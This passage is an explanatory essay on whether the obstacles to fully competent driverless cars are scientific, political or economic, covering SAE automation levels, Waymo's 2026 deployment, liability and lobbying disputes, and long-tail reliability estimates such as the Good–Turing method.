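# Are the obstacles to fully competent AI drivers scientific or political?

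## What full competence at driving means, and the kinds of obstacle to it

A driverless car is a road vehicle that a computer system drives, with no human aboard who can take over. Such cars now carry paying passengers every day. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has offered driverless rides in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024. It operates in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

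No system drives everywhere a person can. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars keep to a bounded area, which covered about 210 square miles before the company added three neighbourhoods in November 2026, and they do not take riders to or from the city's main airport. Waymo has also suspended freeway trips across the country after a ban in California (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

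People disagree about why the gap remains. Some think machines can match humans at driving, as at most tasks, and that law, liability and politics now keep them off most roads. Others think perception and reliability are still unsolved problems. Still others think the cars work well enough but cost too much. Some of this disagreement is about facts, and much of it is about what "able to drive" means.

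### Deployment in December 2026

Waymo is the largest operator in the United States. It counts 13 operating areas, while newspapers count 15 cities (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Earlier in 2026 the company reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). The California regulator's data are more exact but cover only that state. They show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, or roughly 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

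Waymo's fleet had about 4,000 cars in October, according to unnamed people cited by the news site Semafor. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* repeats that figure and reports goals of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. The October figure is consistent with the 3,800 vehicles that Waymo recalled in June, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

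Tesla is harder to assess. On 11 November 2026 it had 1,302 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles, five more than Waymo, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026). Registration allows a car to run without a driver in Texas, but it doesn't show whether the car is in service or has a safety employee inside.

### Full competence, and the SAE levels

Full competence at a task means doing it at least as well as a competent human, in all the conditions in which humans do it, without needing a human to step in. A car that drives very well in only one suburb does not meet this standard, and neither does a car that can travel any road but needs someone in a control room to get it past roadworks.

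The industry uses a different vocabulary, taken from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard published by SAE International, an association of engineers. The standard sorts driving features into six levels according to how the driving is divided between the human and the system.

| Level | What the system does | Who responds when it cannot go on | Where it works |
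|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving; it may warn, or brake in an emergency | The driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The driver, who watches the road throughout | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who watches the road throughout | Limited conditions |
| 3 | The whole driving task | A person who must be ready to take over on request | Limited conditions |
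| 4 | The whole driving task | The system, which brings the car to a safe stop | Limited conditions |
| 5 | The whole driving task | The system, which brings the car to a safe stop | Wherever a typically skilled human could reasonably drive |

The "limited conditions" are called the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours in which a driving system is designed to work. Level 4 means very little unless one knows the domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition for decades, as SAE International points out, because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A driverless taxi in mixed city traffic is also Level 4, but it is far harder to build.

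Level 5 is close to full competence but not identical to it. The levels describe how driving is divided between human and machine, not how well the machine drives, so a Level 5 car could in principle crash more often than people do. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify it. A car designed for Level 5 keeps the label even if it meets a road it cannot handle. The standard also allows remote assistance, in which a human elsewhere advises or instructs a driverless vehicle that has difficulty with a situation. A car that could not have continued without that help needed rescue, so it falls short of full competence.

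Whether driving counts as solved depends on how full competence is defined. Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in one city centre, only in dry weather, and over several years they crash less than human drivers on the same streets. Someone who has Level 4 in mind can fairly call driving solved, because nobody sits at the wheel and the cars deal with their own failures. But when it snows, the company calls its taxis back to the depot, and a passenger who wants to visit a farm 60 miles away can't use one. A human driver of ordinary skill could make the trip without much thought, so someone who defines full competence as matching that driver would say driving is not yet solved.

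By the standard of full competence, driving is clearly unsolved. Both people have described the taxis correctly, and another year of good crash figures from the city centre would not settle their disagreement. SAE International excuses even a Level 5 system from white-out storms, flooded roads and glare ice, where a human driver could not manage either. Full competence allows the same exceptions, but it does require driving in ordinary snow.

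### How a driving system works

A driving system repeats the same cycle many times a second. It senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and, in many designs, lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Software trained on many examples then picks out objects and classifies them as cars, cyclists, traffic cones or lane markings. Next the system estimates where each moving object is likely to be over the coming seconds, often keeping several possibilities open, since a pedestrian at the kerb may step out or wait. A planner chooses a path and speed that keep clear of those predicted positions and obey the traffic rules, and the steering, brakes and motor carry out the plan. If a sensor fails, or conditions move outside the operational design domain, the system brings the car to a stable stop, preferably on the shoulder with the hazard lights on, which SAE International calls a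 minimal risk condition. Even when nothing has broken, the car sometimes cannot interpret what is in front of it. In SAE International's example, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through its cameras, sees an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The car still steers and brakes itself; if the remote worker steered and braked, SAE International would class it as remote driving, which it does not count as automation.

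The empty bag is a useful case because stopping was safe, but the system had still failed at a part of driving that a person does at a glance. A paid worker had to make up for that failure.

### Scientific, political and cost obstacles

An obstacle is scientific when nobody yet knows how to build a system that does a task reliably enough. This includes unsolved engineering as well as missing theory. The "long tail" is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Reliability is counted in "nines", so 99% success is two nines and 99.9% is three. Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week, so a system that gets through 99.99% of rides without trouble, or four nines, would still have trouble on 50 of them every week.

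An obstacle is political when law, regulators, liability, organised opposition or public distrust keep a system from doing a task it could do well enough. The usual standard for "well enough" is the human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. The Los Angeles Times reported that some officials in San Diego objected to Waymo's arrival and asked the state for more authority over when and where the cars may run. If the state agreed and the city then shut out cars that meet the benchmark, the obstacle would be purely political.

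A cost obstacle exists when a system works and is allowed, but is too expensive to build, supervise or maintain at scale. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million and lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The division also includes other ventures, so its loss only roughly indicates Waymo's own finances.

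The map of a driverless service usually doesn't show which kind of obstacle set its boundary. SAE International notes that a manufacturer may restrict a system's operating domain for business reasons, such as revenue potential or risk management, regardless of what the technology can do. When Waymo began serving Torrance in November 2026, its software may only just have become good enough to drive there. The company may equally have been short of cars until then, or have seen more demand elsewhere. SAE International makes the same distinction when it describes Level 5. A system that can drive every road in the United States still counts as Level 5 if only legal or business reasons stop it at the Canadian border.

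### Which obstacle binds

We need a thought experiment to tell which obstacle is binding, because a map cannot show this. An obstacle is binding if removing it, and changing nothing else, would mean more cars drove themselves next year. If removing it would not have that effect, the obstacle may still be real, but something else is holding deployment back for now.

At Los Angeles airport, the obstacle is permission. Waymo already serves neighboring El Segundo and is in talks with airport officials. If they gave permission tomorrow, driverless cars would probably be collecting passengers at the terminals within the year. Making the software twice as reliable would change nothing if the officials' answer stayed the same. Their reason has little to do with fear of robots. In 2025 an airport representative said that the airport would move to integrate Waymo after completing its automated train,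 which has been delayed for years.

The result is reversed on the snowy road to the farm. Where the law already permits driverless cars but no company has one it would send out in snow, making the law more permissive would not put any driverless cars on that road.

In this test, removing the cost obstacle means bringing the cost of a driverless ride down to that of a ride with a human driver. It can't mean making cars free, because cost would then be an obstacle everywhere and always. Removing the political obstacle means allowing any system that meets the human benchmark to operate, with traffic law intact. Removing the scientific obstacle means giving the operator a fully competent system at today's prices and under today's rules. The baseline for comparison is the growth that would have happened anyway, which may be large in Waymo's case, not the number of cars on the road today.

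Orders that regulators issue after a driving fault are hard to classify, because they are legal restrictions with a technical origin. The test is to assume that the regulator's standard stays fixed while the order itself can change. If the regulator would lift the order once engineers had repaired the fault, then the fault was the binding obstacle. If the order would remain in force after the repair, politics is a separate obstacle.

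The test may not identify a single obstacle. In one city, a cheaper car might let an operator put more vehicles on streets where it already has permission, while a change in the law might let it open in the next city. Each change would add cars, so both obstacles bind. In a snowy state that bans driverless cars, however, neither obstacle passes the test alone. Lifting the ban adds no cars because none can cope with the winter, and solving winter driving adds none while the ban remains. Each camp can truthfully say that the other's remedy would achieve nothing. The only way to resolve such cases is to remove obstacles in pairs and see whether that adds cars.

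People in the industry tend to cite several obstacles at once. Sriram reports in *Lyft to expand Waymo robotaxi fleet in Nashville by year-end* that Michael Brous, finance chief of Lyft, a ride-hailing company that maintains Waymo's fleet in Nashville, expects driverless taxis to take "a long time" to reach meaningful scale. His reasons were hardware, regulation, operational challenges and a wider backlash against AI over data centres and job losses. The backlash is a political obstacle that no improvement in a car's driving would affect.

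The answer also varies from place to place. In September 2026 Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles but only dozens in Denver, according to Bloomberg estimates cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Waymo had only just opened to the public in Denver, and new services start small in any climate, so the small fleet there is not by itself evidence that winter weather is an obstacle.

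The answer also changes over time, because clearing one obstacle exposes the next. A company that has a working car and a permit soon needs more vehicles, then depots to charge them and people to assist them remotely. The claim that regulation is holding back driverless cars may be right for one city in 2026 and wrong for the same city two years later, so no one can check it without a place and a date.

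## The case that the remaining obstacles are political

People who think the remaining obstacles are political usually reason in three steps. First, human drivers show that a physical system can drive, so engineers can in principle build a machine that drives as well as they do. Second, existing systems already drive that well or nearly as well. Third, the law, the courts and the groups that lobby over both must therefore be keeping these systems off most roads. Few writers set out all three steps, and most take the first for granted.

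### The human driver as proof of possibility

A person drives with eyes, ears, a sense of motion and a brain. All of these are physical, and nothing known about them suggests that they do anything a machine could not, so a machine could drive at least as well as a competent person. Engineers do not have to copy the human design, since a car can carry lidar and cameras that face every direction at once. The same reasoning applies to reading X-rays, fitting kitchens and most other paid work. A columnist in The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* goes further, arguing that machines are improving at driving with "no clear upper limit", while humans have no realistic prospect of improving in the same way.

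The premise is hard to deny, but it establishes very little. Human drivers prove that the task is possible, but we can't infer from their existence how much work is left, or whether the finished computer would fit in a car and cost less than a driver's wages. Similarly, the sun proves that nuclear fusion releases energy, yet nobody sells electricity from a fusion plant. The premise was also as true in 1950, when no computer could have steered a car through a town, as it is in 2026, so it can't show that only politics stands in the way.

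The premise applies to nearly every human task, so it can't show which ones machines are about to master and which will take decades. It rules out only the view that full competence is impossible. Someone who thinks perception and reliability are unsolved need only hold the much weaker view that nobody yet knows how to achieve it. The political case therefore depends on its second step, a claim about particular machines at a particular time.

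### How close the machines are

Writers made that claim before there was much evidence for it. Morris (2010), in *Street Smarts (or … More on Driverless Cars)*, told New York Times readers that, on the technology, "we're closer than you might think". By May 2011 Google was reporting that its seven test cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with occasional human control and 1,000 miles without human intervention (Melbourne Urbanist, *Are driverless cars coming?*, 2011), the latter roughly a month's driving for an American motorist.

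That same month Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published an early and widely discussed statement of the political case in the New York Times. The International Herald Tribune titled it *Computer, you can drive my car* (Cowen, 2011). Cowen wanted driverless cars to have a fair chance of becoming a product, though he did not claim they were ready, and he feared that existing law would prevent anyone from finding out whether they saved lives. He borrowed the economist Michael Mandel's comparison of regulations to pebbles in a stream, where no single pebble blocks the water but enough of them together do. In a blog post about the column, Marginal Revolution's *In praise of driverless cars, don’t regulate them into oblivion* (2011), Cowen remarked that a computer confused by a construction site might drive round the same block for ever.

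Cowen's column described the driverless car as illegal throughout the United States. Calo (2011), in *On The Legality Of Driverless Vehicles*, agreed with most of the column but called this claim a "serious overstatement", because Cowen had cited no law against the cars. Cowen's only later example was a rule in Falls Church, Virginia, that requires anyone operating a vehicle to give it full attention. Calo doubted that the rule would apply to a car that no person operates. He also worried that a false report of a ban could discourage inventors almost as much as a real ban. In 2011 the law was mostly unclear, and the cars still needed human help.

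Advocates had far better evidence by 2026. In Marginal Revolution's *Trial Lawyers Lobby Against Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver, with many fewer serious injuries than human drivers cause on comparable roads. He limited the claim to the cars' "current operating domains".

Some people discussing AI online make a stronger version of the second step. They argue that Waymo had essentially solved driving between 2021 and 2024, and that liability explains much of why the cars are still absent from most roads. When others object that the cars cope badly with winter, proponents reply that the cars probably manage reasonably well, but not well enough to be safe from lawsuits. That would make snow a political obstacle rather than a scientific one. The reply would be correct if driverless cars crashed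 no more often in snow than human drivers do and companies still kept them off snowy roads for fear of lawsuits, but it is a guess without a substantial crash record from those roads.

Matthew Yglesias, a political journalist, made a more careful case in Slow Boring's *Self-driving cars are underhyped*, apparently in 2024. He argued that people had failed to notice that driverless taxis already existed, but he also wrote that driving was "not a solved problem", that Waymo relied on detailed local maps and that it seemed to be choosing warm cities. In his subtitle, he calls the problems more economic than technical, so he partly agrees with those who think cost is the limiting factor.

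The better evidence, then, supports a narrower claim than the argument needs. Driverless cars may well be good enough to serve many more streets in cities similar to those where they already work. They could still be far from fully competent, as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks they are. Strange Cosmos' *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* quotes him as saying that self-driving cars are "nowhere near done". Someone could agree with Karpathy and still think that politics keeps driverless taxis out of Boston in July.

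Even for those streets, the third step does not automatically follow, because cost may be the limiting factor. Advocates have described several ways politics could hold back a car that is good enough.

### Visible deaths and unseen survivors

Cowen asked readers to suppose that driverless cars would certainly prevent many of the deaths that drunk and reckless drivers cause, but would sometimes malfunction. The evening news might show a car that had spun out of control and killed a child, but it could not show the people the technology had saved, since nobody would know who they were. The public might then demand a halt until engineers had fixed nearly everything.

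Six months earlier, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2010) had applied the same reasoning to officials in *A Bet*, using the example of airport security. People blame the responsible agency if a terrorist blows up an aircraft, but not if the cost and inconvenience of flying push travellers onto the roads, where 1,000 more of them die. Likewise, a regulator who approves a driverless car can expect blame for anyone it kills, but one who refuses approval will get little blame for the people human drivers continue to kill.

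About 40,000 people die on American roads in a bad year. If driverless cars replaced every human driver and halved that number, they would save about 20,000 lives a year, but about 20,000 people would still die in crashes involving them. News coverage could be lopsided, because reporters could identify the people killed but not the people saved.

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, two policy researchers, use the phrase "invisible graveyard" for people who die because a safer technology came late. In *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026), they count more than 278,000 traffic deaths in the United States from 2018 to 2024, the years after Congress failed to pass two bills on driverless cars. They concede that the bills would not have prevented all of these deaths, but they should concede more. In 2017 no company was selling rides to the public in cars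 without a safety driver, and a permissive law could not save lives until a company had a driverless car that worked.

An interview in Reason's *The War on Self-Driving Cars Will Kill People* (2026) shows a legislator reasoning in the way Cowen feared. The journalist John Stossel cited the national death toll to Luis Sepulveda, a New York state senator who wants to require a human driver in every vehicle for hire. Sepulveda answered that a Waymo had struck a child in California. Stossel notes in the article that the child was not hurt. The exchange is weak evidence, though, because Sepulveda's main concern was the jobs of taxi and Uber drivers in his district, and he would presumably keep that concern whatever the casualty figures were.

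Regulators have been timid in fewer places than this argument about blame implies. Caleb Watney of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, admitted in 2017 that he had expected "a lot more pushback than we're seeing" (R Street Institute, *Regulators are eager for driverless cars—and I might lose a bet*). In August 2026 California's utilities commission let Waymo expand into 12 more counties, bringing its total to 18, where most of the state's 39 million people live. Steven Greenhut, who is no admirer of Californian bureaucracy, judged this fairly quick for a request filed in January (R Street Institute, *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*). The permission covered freeways, rural roads, night driving, rain and fog, and the only real exclusion was widespread snow or ice.

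Three months later, Waymo lost access to California's freeways. Josh Pauzé objected in Reason's *Driverless Cars* section that regulators had focused on the cars' risks and overlooked the risks of delay. His objection holds only if the fault behind the ban was small compared with the lives at stake, and unequal blame doesn't show whether it was.

### Liability

Someone injured by a human driver usually recovers no more than the driver's insurance will pay, but someone injured by a driverless car can sue a large company. Lee expected that the manufacturer would almost always be sued and that juries would award far more against it, even if its cars had a much better safety record than human drivers. Lee's reasoning was that jurors would disregard that record after hearing from a victim's grieving husband.

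Suppose a jury awards ten times as much against a company as against a private motorist for the same injury. The company's cars then have to crash a tenth as often as human drivers before its damages per mile fall to the human level. Cars that crashed half as often would spare many people injury but still cost five times as much in damages. This is why Cowen thought wealthy companies might be reluctant to invest, and why he wanted politicians to promise limits on liability for cars that met acceptable standards. Ian Adams of the R Street Institute later took up the same theme, according to the institute's *Adams talks self-driving cars at Institute for Legal Reform*, which warned that the threat of litigation could derail the technology.

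Liability law is still unsettled, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig expects courts to keep deciding cases individually, under ordinary product-liability principles, until legislators write clearer rules. Yet Waymo runs thousands of cars under those principles and, Tabarrok notes in Marginal Revolution, insures each one for $5 million, far more than most drivers carry. Liability has evidently not stopped a company with a good record and a rich parent, although it may have deterred others from starting.

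Tabarrok proposes insuring the vehicle, whether a person or software is driving. He cites Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which one insurer pays the victim directly, without proof of a defect, and then recovers the money from the manufacturer if the software was at fault. Companies with dangerous software would pay through these recoveries and higher premiums. He argues that this would deter carelessness better than lawsuits do, because fleets produce enough data for insurers to price risk accurately.

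Insurers might also encourage the switch to driverless cars without any new law. Human drivers get sued too, and their insurers pay. Conversable Economist's *From the Special-Effects Studio to Your Driveway* (2013) suggests that America's litigious culture and its insurance companies will together create "strong incentives" to adopt driverless cars. The author's insurer already offered a discount to motorists who let it monitor their speed and braking. If driverless cars really are much safer, the same fear of lawsuits that slows their makers should eventually make human driving more expensive to insure.

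### Thousands of governments and no agreed standard

Bradley Tusk, a political strategist who had worked for Uber, raised a different problem. *Why Self-Driving Cars Can't Happen in the U.S. Right Now* (Roberts, 2016) reported his view that thousands of towns, counties and states have authority over vehicles and that any of them could ban self-driving cars, so a car might travel only a few miles before it reached a place that didn't allow it. "If you have to do it town-by-town, autonomous vehicles will never work," Tusk said. He thought only Congress could solve this and did not expect it to. Roberts took the second step of the argument for granted, describing the companies as already overcoming obstacles "like snow and safety".

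Tusk was right about Congress. A decade later the country still had no federal statute on the safety of automated vehicles and had 34 different state laws, as Andrew Miller wrote in Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act, which the industry supports, passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February 2026. A companion measure would let each manufacturer deploy 90,000 vehicles exempt from federal standards written for human drivers, up from the present limit of 2,500 a year.

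Tusk was wrong to treat the local veto as fatal. In California a single decision by a state commission opened 12 counties, and a taxi service is useful even if it never leaves its metropolitan area. Opponents want local governments to have more power. The Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, say they will block any bill that lacks "a right for local communities to determine their own regulations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). Yglesias wrote in Slow Boring that the same tactic is used in American housing policy, where local control lets people stop things without admitting that they want to.

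Yglesias also complained that no regulator had said how safe is safe enough. A driverless company has to assume that a single death could end its service, even though human drivers kill people every day and people are still allowed to drive. He wanted officials to commit in advance to an objective standard, such as "safer than humans on average". The SELF DRIVE Act, the industry's preferred bill, would not set one. It would have companies certify their own systems, and Reason quotes its key terms as "sufficient", "appropriately" and "likely", so a company would still be unsure what safety record would protect it.

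### The groups that stand to lose

Cowen observed in Marginal Revolution that driverless cars could benefit many people but had few groups likely to campaign for them. Commuters who would gain an hour a day do not write to their representatives about it, but taxi drivers who expect to lose their living have a strong reason to, and unions and professional associations can write on behalf of thousands.

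Advocates disagree about which group is the biggest obstacle. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, names the industry that profits from car accidents. Marginal Revolution similarly argues that lawyers earn a great deal from disputes over the roughly $180 billion to $220 billion that American motor insurers pay out each year, and that the lawyers' trade association has lobbied against legislation on driverless cars for nearly a decade. In Reason's *The People Fighting Technology That Could Save Thousands of Lives* (2026), Veronique de Rugy calls the lawyers junior partners to the unions. She cites a count by Brian Chau, head of a technology-policy group, who found that unions accounted for 78% of the organisations opposing the cars, 54% of those that lobbied, and close to 70% of the money spent. Chau concedes that his measures are imperfect.

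The case against the lawyers is also hard to reconcile with the argument from liability. If every driverless crash produced an enormous award against a rich company, trial lawyers would gain from driverless cars. Tabarrok himself says they are anxious to keep the right to sue manufacturers. That is a motive to fight particular clauses in a bill rather than to keep the cars off the road.

Labour groups stalled legislation to legalise driverless cars in at least eight states in 2026, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). In Massachusetts, where every automated vehicle already needs a human operator, the Teamsters are backing a bill to write that requirement into law, while a rival bill would remove it (Prof G Media's *The War on Waymo*). Sepulveda's objection is purely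 political. He told Stossel that he could not support the loss of more than 100,000 jobs "almost overnight", and that Waymo should pay for the disruption.

But organised interests push in both directions. Waymo, Tesla, Uber and the US Chamber of Commerce all support the SELF DRIVE Act, and the companies have beaten the unions before. In 2023 California's governor vetoed a bill on driverless trucks that the Teamsters had repeatedly urged him to sign. 404 Media called the veto the industry's latest lobbying success. Robotaxis had recently received permits in San Francisco after a multimillion-dollar campaign. Counting opponents and their spending shows how much effort they make, but to show that they limit deployment, one would need to know how many cars companies would have put on the road in those eight states had the bills passed. Opponents' motives also have no bearing on whether their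 objections are correct, and some objections have nothing to do with protecting jobs.

### The defence of the rules

Unlike the passenger, the cyclist next to a driverless taxi has not chosen to be exposed to its risks. Opponents of the 2017 bills warned that the public would become "crash test dummies", a phrase the Washington Examiner recalls with scorn. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a researcher who develops this objection by comparing road testing with drug trials. The researcher argues that if a new drug had been linked to as many deaths, the authorities would surely have halted the trial, and the company could not have excused itself by saying that some patients would have died anyway.

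As an objection to testing driverless cars, the comparison with drug trials is weaker than it looks on deaths but stronger on consent. Drug trials usually have a control group, and researchers don't stop a trial because patients died if fewer died on the drug than without it. For driverless cars, the control group is human drivers. But patients agree to take part in a trial, and pedestrians haven't agreed to share the road with driverless cars. An advocate can correctly answer that pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either. Most adults, though, drive or ride in cars, so they impose on others the same kind of risk they accept. A company testing its product, by contrast, takes the profit while strangers share the danger. And even if total deaths fall, driverless cars may kill people whom human drivers would not have killed.

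Defenders of caution also point out that an error in shared code can affect every car that runs it, whereas a bad human driver affects only one car, as a reader of the online magazine The Argument commented. Waymo's recall of 3,800 vehicles in June 2026 shows how many cars a single company may have to recall. Past average crash rates reveal little about such an error before it appears, so a regulator has some reason to limit the size of a fleet even when its record is good.

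Crash figures also leave out some of what the public can reasonably ask of a car. A car that blocks a fire engine may never appear in the injury figures. Dorf on Law (2026) reports that in July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of the federal road-safety agency, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. It adds that San Francisco's mayor, who is friendly to the technology industry, had called for stricter statewide rules. The Amalgamated Transit Union, which represents transit workers, complains that most states lack the legal means even to ticket such a car. If driving "well enough" includes getting out of a fire engine's way, then some rules that look political are responses to a car that cannot yet drive well enough.

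The last defence is that caution now may allow more deployment later. Megan McArdle, a libertarian columnist, agrees that regulators are blamed for tragedies and get no credit for successes. She still argued, in a headline, that self-driving cars "Won't Thrive Without Some Government 'Meddling'". Van Horn (2018), in *McArdle, on Autopilot, Misses a Turn*, graded the headline "F" for principle. Public trust is low. More than 60% of Americans say they would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car, according to UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash*. A survey cited by the Teamsters (2026), who have an interest in the result, found that nearly two-thirds of Illinois voters oppose allowing any driverless vehicles on the state's roads.

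Strict rules might reassure these people, or might confirm their belief that the cars are dangerous. Stossel observes that ridership grows fast wherever the taxis operate, so familiarity may build more trust than any regulation, and bans keep people from getting used to the cars. About 85% of the Americans in the San Diego analysis also expect the cars to destroy jobs in ride-hailing and delivery, and careful testing does nothing to relieve that worry. Still, if Yglesias is right that one death could set off a massive backlash, a company has good reason to expand slowly even where the law allows faster growth.

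## The case that perception and reliability are still unsolved

In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in one of Waymo's early cars. The car drove perfectly, and he thought a product was close. He went on to lead Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and in October 2025 he still considered the problem unfinished. His account, in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, gives one of the main reasons for thinking that the remaining obstacle is scientific. Karpathy believes machines can learn to drive, but he thinks a perfect ride comes early in the work and most people mistake it for a sign that the work is done.

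### Why a good demonstration says little about a good driver

A car that makes a serious mistake once every 100 miles on average will complete a ten-mile ride without one about 90% of the time. A car that makes one every million miles will do so almost every time. The second car is 10,000 times as reliable, but a single perfect ride gives a passenger hardly any evidence about which car it was. The ride rules out only very bad cars, such as one that fails every two or three miles.

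We can infer much more from a perfect ride with a human driver than from one with a machine, which is why an examiner can pass a teenager after less than an hour on the road. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks people misjudge machines because they confuse performance with competence. When a person does something well, we assume they have a range of related abilities, and we are usually right. Someone who can merge into fast traffic will presumably also recognise a flooded road, but a machine can have the first ability without the second.

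Karpathy calls the work that follows a demonstration a "march of nines", where each nine is a tenfold drop in the failure rate. The demonstration is the first nine, and in his experience each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. He thinks his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in five years, or roughly one every two years. At that pace, going from one failure in 100 miles to one in a million would take four more nines, or about eight years.

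Growth makes the remaining failures more visible. An ordinary driver would encounter a once-in-a-million-miles situation about once in a lifetime, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week would encounter it about four times a week. Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, made the same point in a 2025 interview. If a company cuts its failure rate per mile tenfold while its fleet grows tenfold, it will have as many failures each week as before, and newspaper readers may conclude that its cars have not improved.

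Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work is a rule of thumb from his own career. He was unsure how many nines his team had gained, and he did not say whether he was counting failures per mile, per trip or per decision. Later nines could easily take more work, since engineers need ten times as many miles to find a failure that is ten times as rare. For the effort to stay constant, the supply of real or simulated miles has to grow tenfold with each nine. Waymo's paid rides grew about tenfold between May 2024 and 2026, which gave its engineers the exposure they needed but doesn't show that failures per mile fell by the same factor.

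### The mathematics of the long tail

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. In 2018 he estimated that it would take up to a billion miles of road testing, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world, to show that a car has no more than one critical mishap in 100 million miles (Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy*). Even that much testing might not be enough to make the car safe, because that depends on how many kinds of rare situations there are.

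A method for estimating what one has not yet seen comes from wartime codebreaking. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while trying to break the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Applied to driving, the Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next mile holds a new kind of situation ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here n is the number of miles driven and f₁ is the number of kinds of situation that have turned up exactly once. We can see why this works by deleting one mile at random from the log. The chance that the deleted mile contains a kind of situation found nowhere else in the log is f₁ ÷ n, because f₁ of the n miles contain one. The next mile driven should be about as likely to contain a new kind of situation. If a fleet has driven a million miles and met 200 kinds of situation exactly once, it should meet a new kind about every 5,000 miles.

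The estimate assumes that future miles will have the same mix of roads and weather as past ones. It will probably be too low when a company opens in a new city or drives through its first winter.

Koopman compares two imaginary cars. Each meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles, and each car's maker drives a billion test miles and fixes every kind of surprise it meets. The cars differ only in how many kinds of surprise they could meet. The numbers of one-off surprises in this table follow from his assumptions.

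| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between meetings with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds met in a billion test miles | All of them, about ten times each | About 1,000, or 1% |
| Kinds met exactly once | Probably none | About 990 |
| Good–Turing chance of a new kind in the next mile | Close to zero | About one in a million |
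| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

In the heavy-tailed case, fixing about a thousand faults has made the company's car 1% better. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that driving such a car and fixing each failure may never make it acceptably safe.

Real tails probably lie between these extremes, with some kinds of surprise much rarer than others. A common model is a power law. Suppose the second most common kind of situation is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on. The chance of meeting something new then falls with the square root of the miles driven, so a company needs 100 times as many miles to cut that chance tenfold. If the frequencies fall more slowly, in proportion to 1/k^1.25 for the k-th most common kind, the same improvement takes 100,000 times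 as many miles. If a car can handle only what it has already met, each additional nine of reliability requires far more driving than the one before under either law.

The estimate is most reliable when many surprises have been seen only once, which is also when the chance of meeting a new one is high. With 990 one-off surprises, random variation would change the result by only a few per cent. With almost none, the estimate will usually be exactly zero, whether the true rate of new surprises is one in a billion miles or one in a trillion. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved more generally that no method can reliably estimate the chance of an unseen event to within a given percentage of its true value without some assumption about the shape of the tail. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway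 Driving Functions* (2025) presents a method for calculating how many recorded scenarios a dataset needs before one can be confident that it includes every category more common than a chosen frequency, but the method gives no assurance about rarer categories.

Whether driving has a heavy tail is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. But there are reasons to expect a heavy tail. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) traces the problem to the rarity of dangerous events and the huge number of ways road scenes can vary. If a scene has ten features, each with five possible values, there are nearly 10 million combinations.

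But the number of "kinds" depends on how finely situations are divided. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this with data from wearable motion sensors. It first sorts the recordings into 14 activities, then splits those by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, which produces 78 states. The share of activity in thinly covered states rose, although the recordings were the same. With still finer divisions, about 95% of the activity fell in states with fewer than five examples. Driving logs have the same ambiguity, since a cyclist carrying a ladder may count as a new kind of situation or as another cyclist.

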